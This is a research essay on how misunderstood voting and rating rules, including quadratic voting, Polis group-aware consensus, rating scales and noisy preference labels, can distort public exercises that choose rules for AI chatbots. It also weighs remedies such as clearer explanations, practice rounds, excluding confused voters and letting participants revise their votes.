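In quadratic voting, casting n votes for an option costs n² credits, and the typical mistake is to treat credits as votes. Suppose 24 people with 100 credits each vote on two rules for a chatbot, one on medical advice and one on politeness. Ten of them care nine times as much about the medical rule as about the politeness rule. If they understand the price, each spends 82 credits to cast nine votes for the medical rule and one for the politeness rule. If they think one credit buys one vote, each splits the credits 90 to 10, which buys nine votes for the medical rule but three for the politeness rule. In both cases, the other 14 people each cast three votes for the medical rule and eight for the politeness rule, and spend their remaining credits elsewhere. The mistake therefore changes the result from a 132 to 122 win for the medical rule to a 142 to 132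 win for the politeness rule.

| Who treats credits as votes | Medical advice | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 132 | 122 |
| The ten who care most about medical advice | 132 | 142 |
| Everyone | 146 | 128 |

The ten people's favourite loses because they accidentally support its rival. If all 24 make the mistake, the medical rule wins again because the 14 also spread their votes too evenly, casting seven for politeness and four for medical advice. As on Polis, the result changes when the mistake is concentrated on one side.

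The scale from −10 to 10 that Hitzig and colleagues used for CoVal is easier to reverse by accident. Suppose 16 people all strongly want a chatbot to avoid hinting that poor people are lazy. Twelve enter −8, but the other four think the scale measures importance and enter 8. The average is −4, so a quarter of the raters have halved the criterion's weight. If half of them had made the mistake, the weight would have been zero. The filters that removed written entries such as "+1" would not remove an 8 entered in place of −8.

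In pairwise comparisons, random reversals pull every result toward an even split. If a tenth of the choices on All Our Ideas were reversed, a statement that should score 75 would score 70, and one that should score 25 would score 30. The order would stay the same, but the gaps between scores would shrink by a fifth, so an organiser would need about 56 percent more comparisons to tell two statements apart with the same confidence.

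Reversed choices can change the winner when they come mainly from one side. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer a direct answer to a balanced one. If 12 annotators, selected at random, reverse their choice, the direct answer still wins with about 58 votes. If all 12 belong to the majority, it loses 48 to 52. This could happen if the majority received different instructions, such as a bad translation into another language.

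### Wrong labels in the training of reward models

The most direct test of how reversed choices affect reward models is *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026). Wu reversed the choices in 0 to 50 percent of the comparisons in a public human dataset, chosen at random, and trained two reward models of different sizes at each level of reversal. Wu then measured the gap between the scores that a model gave to the better and the worse reply. Reversing 16 percent of the choices halved this gap in the smaller model, while the larger one required 33 percent.

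A developer might not notice a much smaller share of reversed labels. With 10 percent of labels reversed, the share of pairs on which the model picked the preferred reply fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Yet on 11 percent of pairs, it chose a different reply than a model trained on the original labels did.

Wu also tested whether such a model still helps to choose good replies. For each of 200 prompts, a chatbot wrote 64 replies and the reward model picked the best. A model trained on the original labels then judged the picks. The benefit of choosing shrank as the share of reversed labels grew, and it disappeared at 50 percent. But every reward model, including the one trained on pure noise, gave its picks higher scores as the number of replies grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

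*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) measures label noise differently from Wu, which makes its results look more reassuring. Its reward model averaged 0.843 on a standard benchmark when trained on clean labels and 0.757 when half of the labels were arbitrary. An arbitrary label is right about half the time by chance, so only about a quarter of the labels were wrong. In Wu's experiment, 50 percent means that half of the labels were wrong, which leaves nothing to learn from. When *Beyond Binary Preferences* made every label arbitrary, about half were wrong there too, and its model's score fell to 0.532, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

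The model in that paper learned from graded ratings, and small shifts in those ratings had little effect on its benchmark scores, which stayed between 0.808 and 0.846. Participants who are unsure whether to call a reply slightly or clearly better are therefore a minor problem compared with those who confuse better with worse.

#### Errors that follow a pattern

Random reversals change the result least. Wu tested two other patterns, each with 30 percent of labels reversed. The model's choice changed on 23 percent of pairs when the reversed labels were on the pairs with the clearest difference between replies, and on 40 percent when they were on the closest pairs. The second figure is almost as high as when half of all labels were reversed at random. One likely reason is that the second test reversed the labels on all of the closest pairs, leaving no correct labels for similar pairs to outweigh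 the wrong ones.

Mistakes are also most likely in close pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) says that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts, so noise in preference data depends on the prompt. It warns that training a chatbot against a faulty reward model then amplifies the errors, because the chatbot learns to produce whatever that model wrongly rewards.

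Labelling errors that all favour the same side, such as the first reply, are less dangerous than they sound. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, they have the same effect on training as errors that go both ways equally. An organiser can shuffle the order of the replies because it is arbitrary, but shuffling doesn't remove mistakes that affect one group of people or one kind of reply.

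People may not notice when their own answer is reversed. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people chose the better of two chatbot replies and then explained their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected reply under a heading saying they had selected it. Participants noticed only 9 percent of these swaps. Many defended the wrong reply, and one called an answer that confused Lucifer with a planet "specific and accurate". The swaps would have been easier to spot if the page had shown both replies side by side. Still, organisers shouldn't expect participants to complain when a scale or software reverses their answers.

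#### Is it an error or a minority view?

These experiments count a label as right if it matches the original dataset, but people disagree about those labels too. Wu's participants agreed with them only 56 percent of the time. *RLTHF* (2025) treated many of the original labels as mistakes and reversed the human choices that conflicted with a reward model's scores, 25 percent of them in one dataset and 20 percent in another. Chatbots trained on the altered data improved more than those trained on the original data, which the paper takes as a sign that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled.

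Reversing choices that a reward model fails to predict may be right for summaries or helpful answers. But on questions of value, such a choice could just as well come from an unusual opinion as from a mistake, and reversing it would erase the disagreement that the organisers set out to record.

A few mistaken votes on a list of principles, as in the 2023 exercise, usually change nothing but sometimes add or remove a whole principle, whereas a few mistaken comparisons among many thousands change a reward model slightly. Nobody has tested how much a trained model's behaviour depends on a single principle of this kind, so we can only guess how a mistaken vote would affect the chatbot.

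### When people understand the rule and use it

Better understanding of the rules can also change the result, and may not bring it closer to what people want. Group-aware consensus lets a small united group block a statement, as the Computational Democracy Project intended, but a group that knows this can vote strategically.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 participants are in one opinion group and 100 are in another. A statement has 95 percent support in the first group and 85 percent in the second, so it scores 0.81 and should qualify easily. Nine members of the smaller group like the statement but want something they like more to take its place. If they press "Disagree", agreement in their group falls to 76 percent and the score drops to 0.722, just below the 2023 cut-off. Nine people have then removed a statement that 94 percent of participants support, which they could not have done under majority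 rule.

Participants who wanted to vote strategically would have had some difficulty. The cut-off emerged only after the vote, so they would have had to guess which statements were close to it. They also couldn't choose which statements to vote on, because the software decides what each person sees next. Few participants in an AI exercise have enough at stake to try, though an organised campaign might.

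Evidence from a related system suggests that such campaigns can work. On the social network X, users rate notes that add context to posts, and the Community Notes system publishes those that people with different views find helpful. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites simulations in which 5 to 20 percent of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes they targeted. It also cites work showing that accounts can manipulate the system by pretending to agree across party lines. In Polis, campaigners could do something similar by voting like the smaller group on most statements to join it, then using its greater weight on the few statements that matter to them. Community Notes uses a different formula, so the percentages don't apply to Polis.

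*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) argues that a small group with strong shared objections should be able to rule out an option, even if others value it highly. It also measures this blocking power and cites a proof that a rule can leave no acceptable options if it guarantees every group more veto power than its share of the voters. If veto power equals that share, a tenth of the voters could exclude a tenth of the options.

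Under the multiplied score, a group's power to block a statement depends on how united the group is, not on its size. A united tenth of participants can keep any statement off the list as long as enough other statements remain to fill it, because the organisers go down the ranking until they have enough ideas. A group that rejects every statement gains nothing, because its share of agreement is then about equally low for all of them and the other group's votes decide the order.

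*Community by Design* (2025) says that the multiplied score captures a crucial goal but calls it "largely ad hoc". *Needs More Ratings* similarly says that nobody has formally worked out what systems of this type guarantee, so manipulation is hard to anticipate.

The main danger is that only one side understands the rule. If both groups vote sincerely, it makes no difference who knows the formula, but if only the smaller group learns how to block, it can shape the list without the larger group noticing.

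### What the 2023 data could still show

The voting data from Collective Constitutional AI are public, but no published reanalysis appears to look for misunderstanding in them. *C3AI* (2025), which develops a method for writing and testing constitutions, reused the statements with the most agreement and the most disagreement as source material for principles. Gelauff mentions Collective Constitutional AI but reports only pooled results for all 119 conversations.

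The data can't show what any participant believed. They could show how fragile the list of rules was:

1. Recalculate the 2023 list from the votes, to confirm that the method reproduces it.
2. Reverse a random 10 percent of the votes in one opinion group, recalculate the scores, and take statements from the top until there are 95 ideas.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each statement keeps its place.
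4. Do the same for the other group, for both groups together, and for negatively worded statements only.
5. Run everything once with the original opinion groups and once with groups recalculated from the altered votes.

The real votes already contain whatever mistakes participants made, so the simulation would measure how sensitive the list is to further mistakes. It couldn't show how many of the 2023 principles are on the list because of the original mistakes. But if nearly all of them kept their places at 10 percent, how many participants understood the buttons would matter much less.

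As a second test, an analyst could check whether participants overlooked the word "not". Huang and colleagues found that more than half of the public's principles encourage good behaviour, while Anthropic's own constitution concentrates more on discouraging bad behaviour. They read this as a difference in outlook, which is probably mostly right, but participants who missed a "not" would also shift the list towards principles that encourage good behaviour. The analyst could pair statements that express the same idea positively and negatively, then check whether the negative versions scored lower and whether the same people contradicted themselves.

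Anyone who tries this should first check which number stands for "Agree". Gelauff found that the Polis database records an agree as −1 and a disagree as +1, while its exported files use the opposite signs. An analyst who mixed them up would reverse every vote, and the statement with 90 and 85 percent support would score 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015. Experts can miss errors this large. Wu recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, affected which reply counted as better in nearly half of the examples. Somebody found it months after the release by inspecting the data by hand.

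## How to explain the rule, and which explanations work

If a pilot shows that people misread the rule, the organiser can simplify it, write clearer instructions, add worked examples or a practice round, show people live how their votes count, or explain the result afterwards. Most studies of these remedies come from outside AI exercises. In those studies, training often taught people a rule, but it improved their test scores more than their choices. One accurate explanation made people's answers less honest.

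### A simpler rule

An organiser can resolve a misunderstanding by changing the rule to match what participants believe. A participant who assumes that passing on Polis leaves a statement's score unchanged would be right if the organiser left passes out of the calculation. But a statement that almost everyone skips could then reach the final list. In a group where 5 people agree and 95 pass, the smoothed share would be 6/7, or 86 percent, compared with 6 percent under the present formula. Requiring a minimum number of agree and disagree votes would prevent this, but the organiser would have to explain that requirement too.

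A designer can also keep the rule and change how people answer. In a second-price sealed-bid auction, everyone submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best bid is what the item is worth to the bidder, yet people often bid something else. According to research cited in *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), they do better when the price rises on a clock and they decide when to drop out, even though the same rule determines who wins and what they pay. The clock probably helps because bidders only have to decide whether they would still buy at the current price.

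Quadratic voting could use a similar method. Participants would rate how much they care about each option, and the software would do the squaring and spend their credits for them. They couldn't mistake credits for votes because they would never see them. Rating every option as vital would gain them nothing because their budgets would still be fixed. Organisers would need to test this method before relying on it.

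### Clearer instructions

A longer explanation of ranked-choice voting did not raise support for it in a survey of Americans by Anthony, Kimball and colleagues (2021), reported in *Support for Ranked Choice Voting and Partisanship of Voters*. Some respondents read a one-sentence description, and others read a longer one that covered how votes transfer. The survey didn't test comprehension, so the longer description may have improved understanding without raising support. The paper also cites research in which voter guides substantially reduced confusion.

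The organiser also has to decide whether to explain how the rule works or what it means for the participant. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, looked for descriptions that let people see why an honest ranking is best for them. The usual description of the medical match, which follows applicants as hospitals provisionally keep or reject them, makes this hard to see. In a "menu" description, other people's rankings determine which places you could get, and you receive whichever of those places you ranked highest. Your ranking can't change what is on the menu, so you have no reason to misstate it.

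*Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* tested this idea on 542 people. Each competed with three computerised participants for four prizes worth different amounts of money. Each person read one of five descriptions, completed training that matched it, and ranked the prizes in ten paid rounds. They then answered 18 questions about whether honest ranking pays.

| Description | Average test score | Honest rankings |
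|---|---|---|
| No explanation of the procedure | 54% | 48% |
| All the steps, usual version | 56% | 56% |
| All the steps, menu version | 58% | 50% |
| Formal definition in everyday words | 62% | 53% |
| Menu idea only, in two sentences | 71% | 59% |

Most people who studied the usual steps learned them well. In the last training task, 76 percent worked out the result of a new case without help on their first try. Yet they scored about the same on the honesty test as people who had read nothing about the procedure. Similarly, a Polis participant might be able to multiply 0.90 by 0.85 without realising that her own pass lowers a score.

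The two-sentence description raised the average score by 17 points. Practice may account for some of the gain, because the training questions resembled the test. But people who read the formal definition answered almost the same training questions and scored 9 points lower, so the wording itself seems to have helped. The effects were smaller among people recruited online than among university students, and AI exercises mostly recruit online.

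People's choices improved less than their test scores. Those who read the two-sentence description ranked honestly in 59 percent of rounds, compared with 48 percent for those given no explanation. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap that large, though it is the largest of ten possible comparisons. People who scored below about 75 percent on the test ranked honestly around half the time, regardless of their exact score. Those who scored higher mostly ranked honestly in 80 to 100 percent of rounds. Careful people may do well at both the test and the ranking, but the pattern suggests that making everyone slightly less confused would change few choices.

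Organisers can't use a menu description for group-aware consensus, because voting honestly isn't always a participant's best strategy under that rule. They can ask people to vote honestly, but they shouldn't tell them that doing so is always in their interest.

### Worked examples and practice

People seem to learn more by changing an example than by reading one. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked 199 people to work out how an algorithm made university admissions decisions. Some browsed examples that showed a student's details and the decision. Others could change the details and see the effect on the decision. Some people in each group also saw a chart of how much each detail contributed.

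People who could change the details scored higher on a quiz and felt they understood more, but took longer. The chart improved quiz scores without making people feel better informed. Neither feature affected trust in the algorithm, and people who understood it better didn't trust it more.

For a Polis exercise, the equivalent would be a page where participants set the level of agreement in two invented groups, add a pass, and watch the score change. The display has to make each change visible. When Cheng and colleagues tested early designs, one person couldn't tell whether the tool had registered a change, so the team made the tool visibly refresh the decision every time. In a large group, one vote might lower a score from 0.743 to 0.735. A tool that rounded to one decimal place would show 0.7 both times, and participants would conclude that their votes do nothing.

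A practice round could go further. In the matching experiment, training on the full steps started with a guided case, offered a video with the second, and left people to solve the third alone. A Polis organiser could have participants vote on five statements about an office lunch, predict which will score highest, and then see the calculation. Lunch is a better subject than chatbots because an example about chatbots might influence the real votes. Five extra votes would add about a seventh to the 34 that the average participant cast in 2023.

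### Live feedback on how a vote counts

Feedback on people's real answers is riskier. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) studied a payment rule that economists designed to reward honest guesses. A computer picked a red or a blue urn, and participants reported the probability that it was red. For the first guess in each round, they already knew the answer and only had to repeat it.

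Suppose the chance of red was 80 percent. Reporting 80 gave a participant an 84 percent chance of winning $8, and reporting 70 lowered this to 83 percent. But the screen showed her chances for red and blue separately. Moving from 80 to 70 lowered her chance of winning from 96 to 91 percent if the urn was red, and raised it from 36 to 51 percent if the urn was blue. That looks like a good trade to anyone who forgets that blue is unlikely, and many people reported numbers too close to 50.

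False reports were much less common when the researchers left these figures out. When people learned the figures gradually, through feedback after each round, false reports started at the same low rate but rose to match the rate among people who had full information from the start. With a calculator that combined the two figures, reports no longer skewed towards 50, but many people still misreported. An earlier version of the study, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), put the error rate with full information above 40 percent. A later review by the same researchers, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods of this kind discourage truthful answers.

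Participants in AI exercises don't earn money for accurate guesses, so these rates don't apply to them. But an AI exercise could have the same problem, because details about consequences lead people to calculate, and they may do it badly. Live scores could discourage honest passes and show strategic voters which statements they could block. It seems safer to let people experiment with invented votes and to hide the real scores until voting closes.

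### Explaining the result afterwards

In a one-off exercise, explaining the result can't improve anyone's vote, but it can help people check the result and decide whether to accept it. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* showed 180 students two outcomes of an imaginary city budget vote. One came from a rule that funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. The other came from the Method of Equal Shares, which gives each voter an equal share of the budget and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it together.

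Suppose 100 voters have 10,000 francs to spend and every project costs 2,000. Sixty voters support the same five projects in the city centre, and the other forty support two in the suburbs. Under the most-votes rule, the five central projects get all the money. Under Equal Shares, the sixty voters control 6,000 francs and get three projects, while the forty control 4,000 and get both of theirs.

The researchers asked each student to rate how fair each outcome was, from −2 to 2, before and after giving them one of three explanations.

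| Explanation | Fairness of most-votes outcome | Fairness of Equal Shares outcome |
|---|---|---|
| How each rule works | 0.11 → 0.16 | 0.54 → 1.03 |
| How many voters got projects they wanted | Slightly negative → slightly positive | 0.63 → 0.80 |
| How the money was spread across districts and types of project | Near zero → −0.31 | 0.64 → 0.97 |

All three explanations made Equal Shares look fairer, but the study didn't test whether anyone understood it. Among students who read how the rules work, 49 percent said they understood Equal Shares "a lot" or "a great deal", compared with 87 percent for the most-votes rule. One of the researchers had helped invent Equal Shares, and the explanation emphasised its equal division of money, so students may have been responding partly to a favourable description.

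The Swiss city of Aarau used Equal Shares in 2023 to divide 50,000 francs. Its website explained the method before the vote and showed afterwards how the money was spread across districts. The method funded 17 projects, while the most-votes rule would have funded 7. An AI organiser could publish a similar comparison, listing the statements that majority rule would have added to or removed from the constitution.

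*Explainability in Mechanism Design* (2022), a survey of research on explaining voting and allocation, describes experiments in which explanations increased satisfaction or convinced people that a result was fair. Organisers may want both effects, but a misleading explanation could also produce them.

#### Trust without knowledge of the rule

An experiment in *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) shows how far trust and knowledge can diverge. 181 American online workers voted on three proposals, including one to raise the minimum wage to $30 an hour. Then 86 of them explored a visualisation that arranged other people by how strongly they were likely to support the proposal. A language model had predicted this support from interviews, and it was right about whether people were for or against 82 percent of the time. Clicking on a person opened a short life story and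 recordings of that person talking about relevant experiences. Finally, everyone saw whether the proposal had passed.

The visualisation raised trust in the outcomes by 0.71 standard deviations among people who hadn't been interviewed. They also said they had learned much more about other participants, and they rated people with opposing views as more rational. Their self-rated understanding of how the decisions were made rose by 0.77 standard deviations, but the study didn't test whether they understood the rule.

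The decisions were staged. To study how people accept losing, the researchers made every decision go against the participant's own vote and chose which people to display so that their average support matched the decision. Participants read that the majority had decided, so those who felt they understood how the decisions were made were probably wrong. One participant who had seen the visualisation described a decision as "what the majority wanted", while another who hadn't seen it more accurately called the process "rigged".

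Hearing why others disagree may still help people accept a genuine result. The effect on trust was much weaker, though, at about 0.18 standard deviations, among people who had earlier given a 45-minute interview to an AI system. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and were more bothered by losing. Participants who have spent an hour answering an AI company's questions could feel the same way.

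### AI assistants as explainers

An assistant could answer each participant's questions about the rule, such as what happens if they pass. Inclusive.AI offered one but didn't report whether it helped. In an experiment by Fulay and colleagues, an AI interviewer made people feel more heard. It asked about their lives and opinions and didn't explain the rule, so the result is little evidence about whether an assistant can teach it.

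The interviewer's script shows how an assistant might steer people. One question asked about concerns over a $30 minimum wage, and the instructions let the interviewer suggest higher prices or fewer jobs if the person couldn't think of any. Another question asked what people would do with extra money, so the script prompted people to think about both sides. The interview had no significant effect on support for the proposal, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a drop of 0.7 points on the survey's scale.

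An assistant can affect the vote by teaching tactics, even if it never mentions an issue. If a participant asks how to keep a statement off the list, an accurate answer is that a few disagree votes from the smaller group may be enough. People who thought to ask would then have an advantage over those who didn't. If the assistant refused to answer, people who could work out the tactic themselves would have the advantage. The organiser can reduce this inequality by publishing every answer where all participants can read it. A company also has a conflict of interest when its own chatbot explains a vote on how that chatbot should behave.

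To limit these risks, the organiser could restrict the assistant to an approved explanation and invented examples, and give it no access to the real statements or the participant's votes. She could then offer the assistant to a random half of the participants, give the other half a page with the same information, and compare the two groups' comprehension and votes. If the votes differ, she needs to read the conversations to find out whether people corrected mistakes or followed the assistant's lead.

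### Simple rules and protection for minorities

Majority approval takes one sentence to explain: a statement joins the list if more than half of the voters agree with it. The best argument for it is that anyone can check the result by counting the votes. If only analysts could reproduce the result, everyone else would have to trust it. Participants who notice an error can challenge the organisers, who have no groups or formulas to adjust. Knowing more about the rule also brings little advantage, since a participant who wants a statement on the list can do no better than vote for it.

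The counterargument is that even a perfectly clear rule can leave some people with nothing. If 900 of 1,000 participants think alike, majority approval can fill the whole list without any votes from the other 100, who will have to use the same chatbot. People may also care more about how a rule treats them than about being able to calculate its result. Before reading any explanation, 87 percent of the students in the budget experiment rated the Equal Shares outcome as fairer than the most-votes outcome. Students tended to rate the most-votes outcome as fairer when more of their own favourites won, but this link was not significant for Equal Shares.

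That supports protecting minorities, but not necessarily by multiplying scores. Equal Shares gives a small group its part of the budget. Group-aware consensus lets a small group block what others want, and the students never judged a rule of that kind.

Organisers can also protect minorities with a rule that is easier to explain. Much of the difficulty in explaining group-aware consensus comes from the multiplication. Remesh's rule needs no multiplication, because a statement's score is its support in the group that likes it least. A small united group could still block statements, and participants would still need to know where the groups came from. Grouping participants by age or region would make that easier to explain, but these groups might not match the real divisions in opinion.

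The Polis developer who found group-aware consensus "a little harder to explain" had a point, but an explanation can cover the essentials in under 80 words:

> Software sorts participants into groups that vote alike. For each statement, we find the share of each group's voters who press "Agree", then multiply those shares. With two groups, if 90% of one and 80% of the other agree, the statement scores 0.72. A statement therefore needs support in every group to score well. Pressing "Pass" lowers the score as much as pressing "Disagree". We edit the top-scoring statements into rules for the chatbot. Please vote for what you think.

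This explanation leaves out the smoothing and the fact that groups can change as votes arrive, which most people don't need to know to vote. It does include the points that a majority may not be enough and that passing has a downside. The organiser should still test it on people first, asking them both how the score works and what their next pass would do, because many people in the matching experiment could do the calculation without seeing what it meant for them.

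## What to do with votes cast under a misunderstanding

Even a well-tested explanation will leave some participants with false beliefs about the rule. Suppose 1,000 people vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and 320 of them then fail the comprehension check. The organiser has to decide what to do with their votes.

What to do with a participant's votes depends partly on which question she got wrong. If she mistakenly thinks the majority wins, she may still have voted her opinion every time, so removing her votes would discard good information. But if she reversed a rating scale, her votes record the opposite of what she wants.

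| Choice | Accuracy | Representativeness | Equal standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all votes | Any mistakes stay in the result | Unchanged | Every vote counts, though a mistaken one may count against the person who cast it |
| Exclude people who failed | Removes some mistakes and many correct votes | Worse if some groups fail more often | People who failed have no say |
| Exclude, then reweight | The same, with more random error | Restores the mix, but only for the characteristics in the weights | Some votes count extra and others count for nothing |
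| Let people revise | Best, if people return and understand the correction | Depends little on who returns, if first votes stand by default | Everyone keeps a vote |
| Publish results with and without | Shows how much the choice matters | Shows whose views exclusion removes | Depends on which result the organiser uses |

### How exclusion changes the mix

Suppose 400 of the 1,000 participants have a college degree, and 20 percent of them fail the check, compared with 40 percent of the other 600. In total, 150 graduates and 360 others agree with a statement. Everyone voted as they intended, and within each group the people who failed agreed with the statement as often as the people who passed.

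| | All participants | Only those who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 400 (40%) | 320 (47%) |
| Others | 600 (60%) | 360 (53%) |
| Agree with the statement | 510 (51%) | 336 (49.4%) |

Under majority approval, the statement would lose its place although nobody had pressed a wrong button.

The organiser could restore the original mix by counting each remaining graduate as 1.25 people and each remaining non-graduate as 1.67. Support would return to 51 percent, but only because the people who failed held the same views as the remaining people in their group. The margin of error would also grow from 3.1 to 3.8 points.

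On Polis, group-aware consensus depends on the share of each opinion group that agrees, so giving everyone in a group the same extra weight changes almost nothing. Excluding members who fail the check can change the result a lot, because if half of a 40-person group is excluded, each remaining member has twice as much influence on the group's share.

The check doesn't reliably separate people who understood the rules from people who didn't, either. If it was a single question with four options, and people who didn't know the answer guessed at random, about 107 of the 680 who passed did so by luck. Excluding those who failed would keep the lucky guessers' votes and discard the votes of people who knew just as much.

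Survey researchers disagree about how much screening distorts a sample. *Surviving the screens* (Blatte and Schaffner, 2026) reviews research in which young, male, Black and less educated people failed attention checks more often, and cites a warning that overusing such checks can remove people from groups that are already hard to recruit. But *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias* found that performance on one kind of attention check was largely unrelated to people's politics or demographics. Comprehension differs from attention, and the evidence on whether it varies with education is also mixed, so an organiser has to look at who failed her own check.

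Exclusion also means that participants have to earn the right to be counted. American states once used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. An organiser who uses a comprehension check has no such aim, but the check can have a similar effect on a group that fails it more often.

### When cleaner data give a worse answer

*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) tested three ways of removing people who answer untruthfully to collect survey rewards, using a survey of 11,114 Americans conducted just after the 2024 presidential election. Trap questions, such as whether the person had visited the International Space Station, flagged 18 percent of respondents. A commercial screening service flagged nearly half, and matching people to voter records removed 64 percent.

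Before screening, the survey showed Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48 percent, about two points too low for Trump. After screening, Harris led by 3, 6 or 7 points, depending on the method, even though Mercer had reweighted each sample by age, sex, education, race and region. The genuine respondents probably leaned towards Harris, while many of the bogus ones said they had voted for Trump, the winner, so the two errors had roughly cancelled out before screening.

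The trap questions did improve the data in other ways, such as cutting the share of people who answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions from 7 percent to 1 percent. Matching to voter records made that problem worse, because it mostly removed genuine respondents who didn't want to give their names. Confused participants differ from bogus respondents, but excluding them carries the same risk of removing one error and exposing another.

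The choice can matter even more when people misunderstand the task. In *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States*, Bansback, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2012) asked Canadians to choose between ten years with a health problem and fewer years in full health. If someone thinks eight healthy years are as good as ten with the problem, the problem gets a value of 0.8. Health economists use such values to decide which treatments are worth their cost.

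Of the 2,033 people who finished, the researchers excluded 888 (44 percent) from the main analysis because their answers suggested they hadn't understood or engaged with the task. Some gave all five health states the same value, and others repeatedly valued a worse state above a milder one. Moderate trouble with walking had a value of 0.843 without these people and 0.493 with them. Curing the problem for ten years would therefore be worth 1.6 years of healthy life in the main analysis, but 5.1 years with them included.

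Reweighting could not have closed that gap, because the excluded people were much like the rest in age, education and income. The higher value seems more believable, since few people would give up half their remaining life to avoid a moderate walking problem. But AI exercises should not copy the way the researchers chose their exclusion rules. They started with people who had no apparent problems and loosened the rules until the people they added gave systematically different answers. They also excluded anyone who rated more than three of the five states as worse than death, which could be a sincere view. On questions of value, rules like these could remove a minority for disagreeing. If an organiser excludes anyone, the decision should depend on that person's answers to the check, not on their votes.

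*Logical inconsistencies in time trade-off valuation of EQ-5D-5L health states* argues that a study meant to represent society should not exclude people who are prone to contradictory answers. It also found that contradictions depended on the interviewer and on how the interview went. If a third of participants fail a check, the organiser may have explained the rule badly, in which case excluding them would penalise them for the organiser's mistake.

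### Letting people correct their votes

Revision lets the organiser find out whether a misunderstanding affected someone's votes. In *Valuation of the EQ-5D-5L with composite time trade-off for the German population*, 100 people each valued ten health states and then saw the ranking that their answers implied. They could flag answers they wanted to reconsider but couldn't replace them. In *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan (2026) dropped the answers that participants said they would reconsider. This lets participants decide which of their answers are doubtful, and removes those answers without removing the people who gave them.

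The organiser should not push people towards consistent answers. In *Similar responses to EQ-5D-3L by two elicitation methods*, participants saw how many times they had contradicted themselves and were asked to improve their results, though they could keep their original answers. Some may have changed honest answers to get a better score.

Revision helps less when people weren't paying attention. When Blatte and Schaffner pointed out to survey respondents that they had given contradictory answers, the respondents' attention didn't improve for the rest of the survey.

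In an AI exercise, the organiser could explain the misunderstood point, show participants their votes and ask whether they want to change any. The organiser should offer this to all 1,000 participants, because some who passed were guessing and because giving only some people a second chance would be unfair. She should hide the scores, so that people can't see which changed votes would most affect the result, and keep the original votes for comparison. If someone doesn't return, their original votes should stand, since discarding them would also exclude that person.

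### Choosing a main result, or starting again

The organiser can publish results with and without the people who failed, but she still needs one list of rules to train the chatbot. Before anyone sees the votes, she should say which analysis will produce that list. Otherwise she could pick whichever list she prefers.

Publishing several versions of the results is still useful. *Estimation of Health State Utility Values in Fabry Disease* recalculated its results under seven alternative sets of exclusion rules. The average values followed the same pattern every time, but under two sets no health state was valued as worse than death. A reader can therefore trust the pattern more than the finding that some states are worse than death. An AI organiser could adopt the statements that appear on both of her lists and put the others to a second vote with a better explanation.

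If some participants failed a question about the rule, I would offer them a chance to revise their votes, keep all the votes in the main result, and publish the list produced without theirs for comparison. If they misread the buttons or the scale, there is a stronger case for leaving out the affected answers, but only when the organiser can identify those answers and can't reach the people who gave them.

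Sometimes the problem is too widespread for these remedies. *Valuing health-related quality of life*, which produced an earlier set of health values for England, excluded 84 participants with clearly problematic answers and kept 912. An independent check, *The EQ-5D-5L Value Set for England*, still found that 47 percent of respondents had valued more than a fifth of the health states inconsistently. It also found serious faults in the statistical model. NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the National Health Service, declined to use the values and recommended a new study with stricter oversight.

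Rowen and colleagues interviewed 1,200 people for the new study. According to NICE, independent experts reviewed the plan in advance and checked the data at set points. ABPI's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (2026) reports that NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new values. Replacing the English values took years, but a company could repeat an online vote in weeks, so starting again is more realistic for an AI organiser than it was for NICE.

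### Does a decision need voters who understand it?

Even if the 320 people voted exactly as they intended, they may object that they took part in a decision without knowing how it worked. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that political legitimacy rests on informed consent, so the rules must be evident to everyone, and everyone must know that they are. People can't commit themselves to something they don't understand. In their view, ordinary voting passes this test because "one person, one vote" makes equality visible.

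The publicity requirement is the idea that people should be able to see how their institutions work, and philosophers disagree about how much it demands. John Rawls described a well-ordered society as one in which everyone accepts the same principles of justice and knows that the others do too. Thomas Christiano asks only that people be able to see, with reasonable effort, that their institutions treat them as equals. G. A. Cohen denied that justice needs publicity at all, arguing that a principle can be just even if nobody can check whether others follow it.

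A strict version of the requirement would rule out many elections. Many German and New Zealand voters can't say which of their two votes decides how many seats each party gets, and few people would call those parliaments illegitimate for that reason. A weaker version, which requires only that people be able to find out the rules, seems more reasonable. The 2023 Anthropic exercise met it only in part, because a determined participant could have looked up how Polis scores statements but not the cut-off, which emerged after the vote.

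Elections also have a safeguard that AI exercises may lack. A voter who can't describe the electoral system can rely on rival parties, courts and journalists who understand it and would object to a false count. When a company chooses the aggregation rule, counts the votes and edits the results, there may be nobody with opposing interests to check its work. An independent reviewer could provide some of that protection without every participant having to learn the rule.

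#### Can good results replace understanding?

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) distinguishes two reasons for letting the public choose an AI's values. Public choice may produce better results, and it may prevent some people from illegitimately imposing their values on others.

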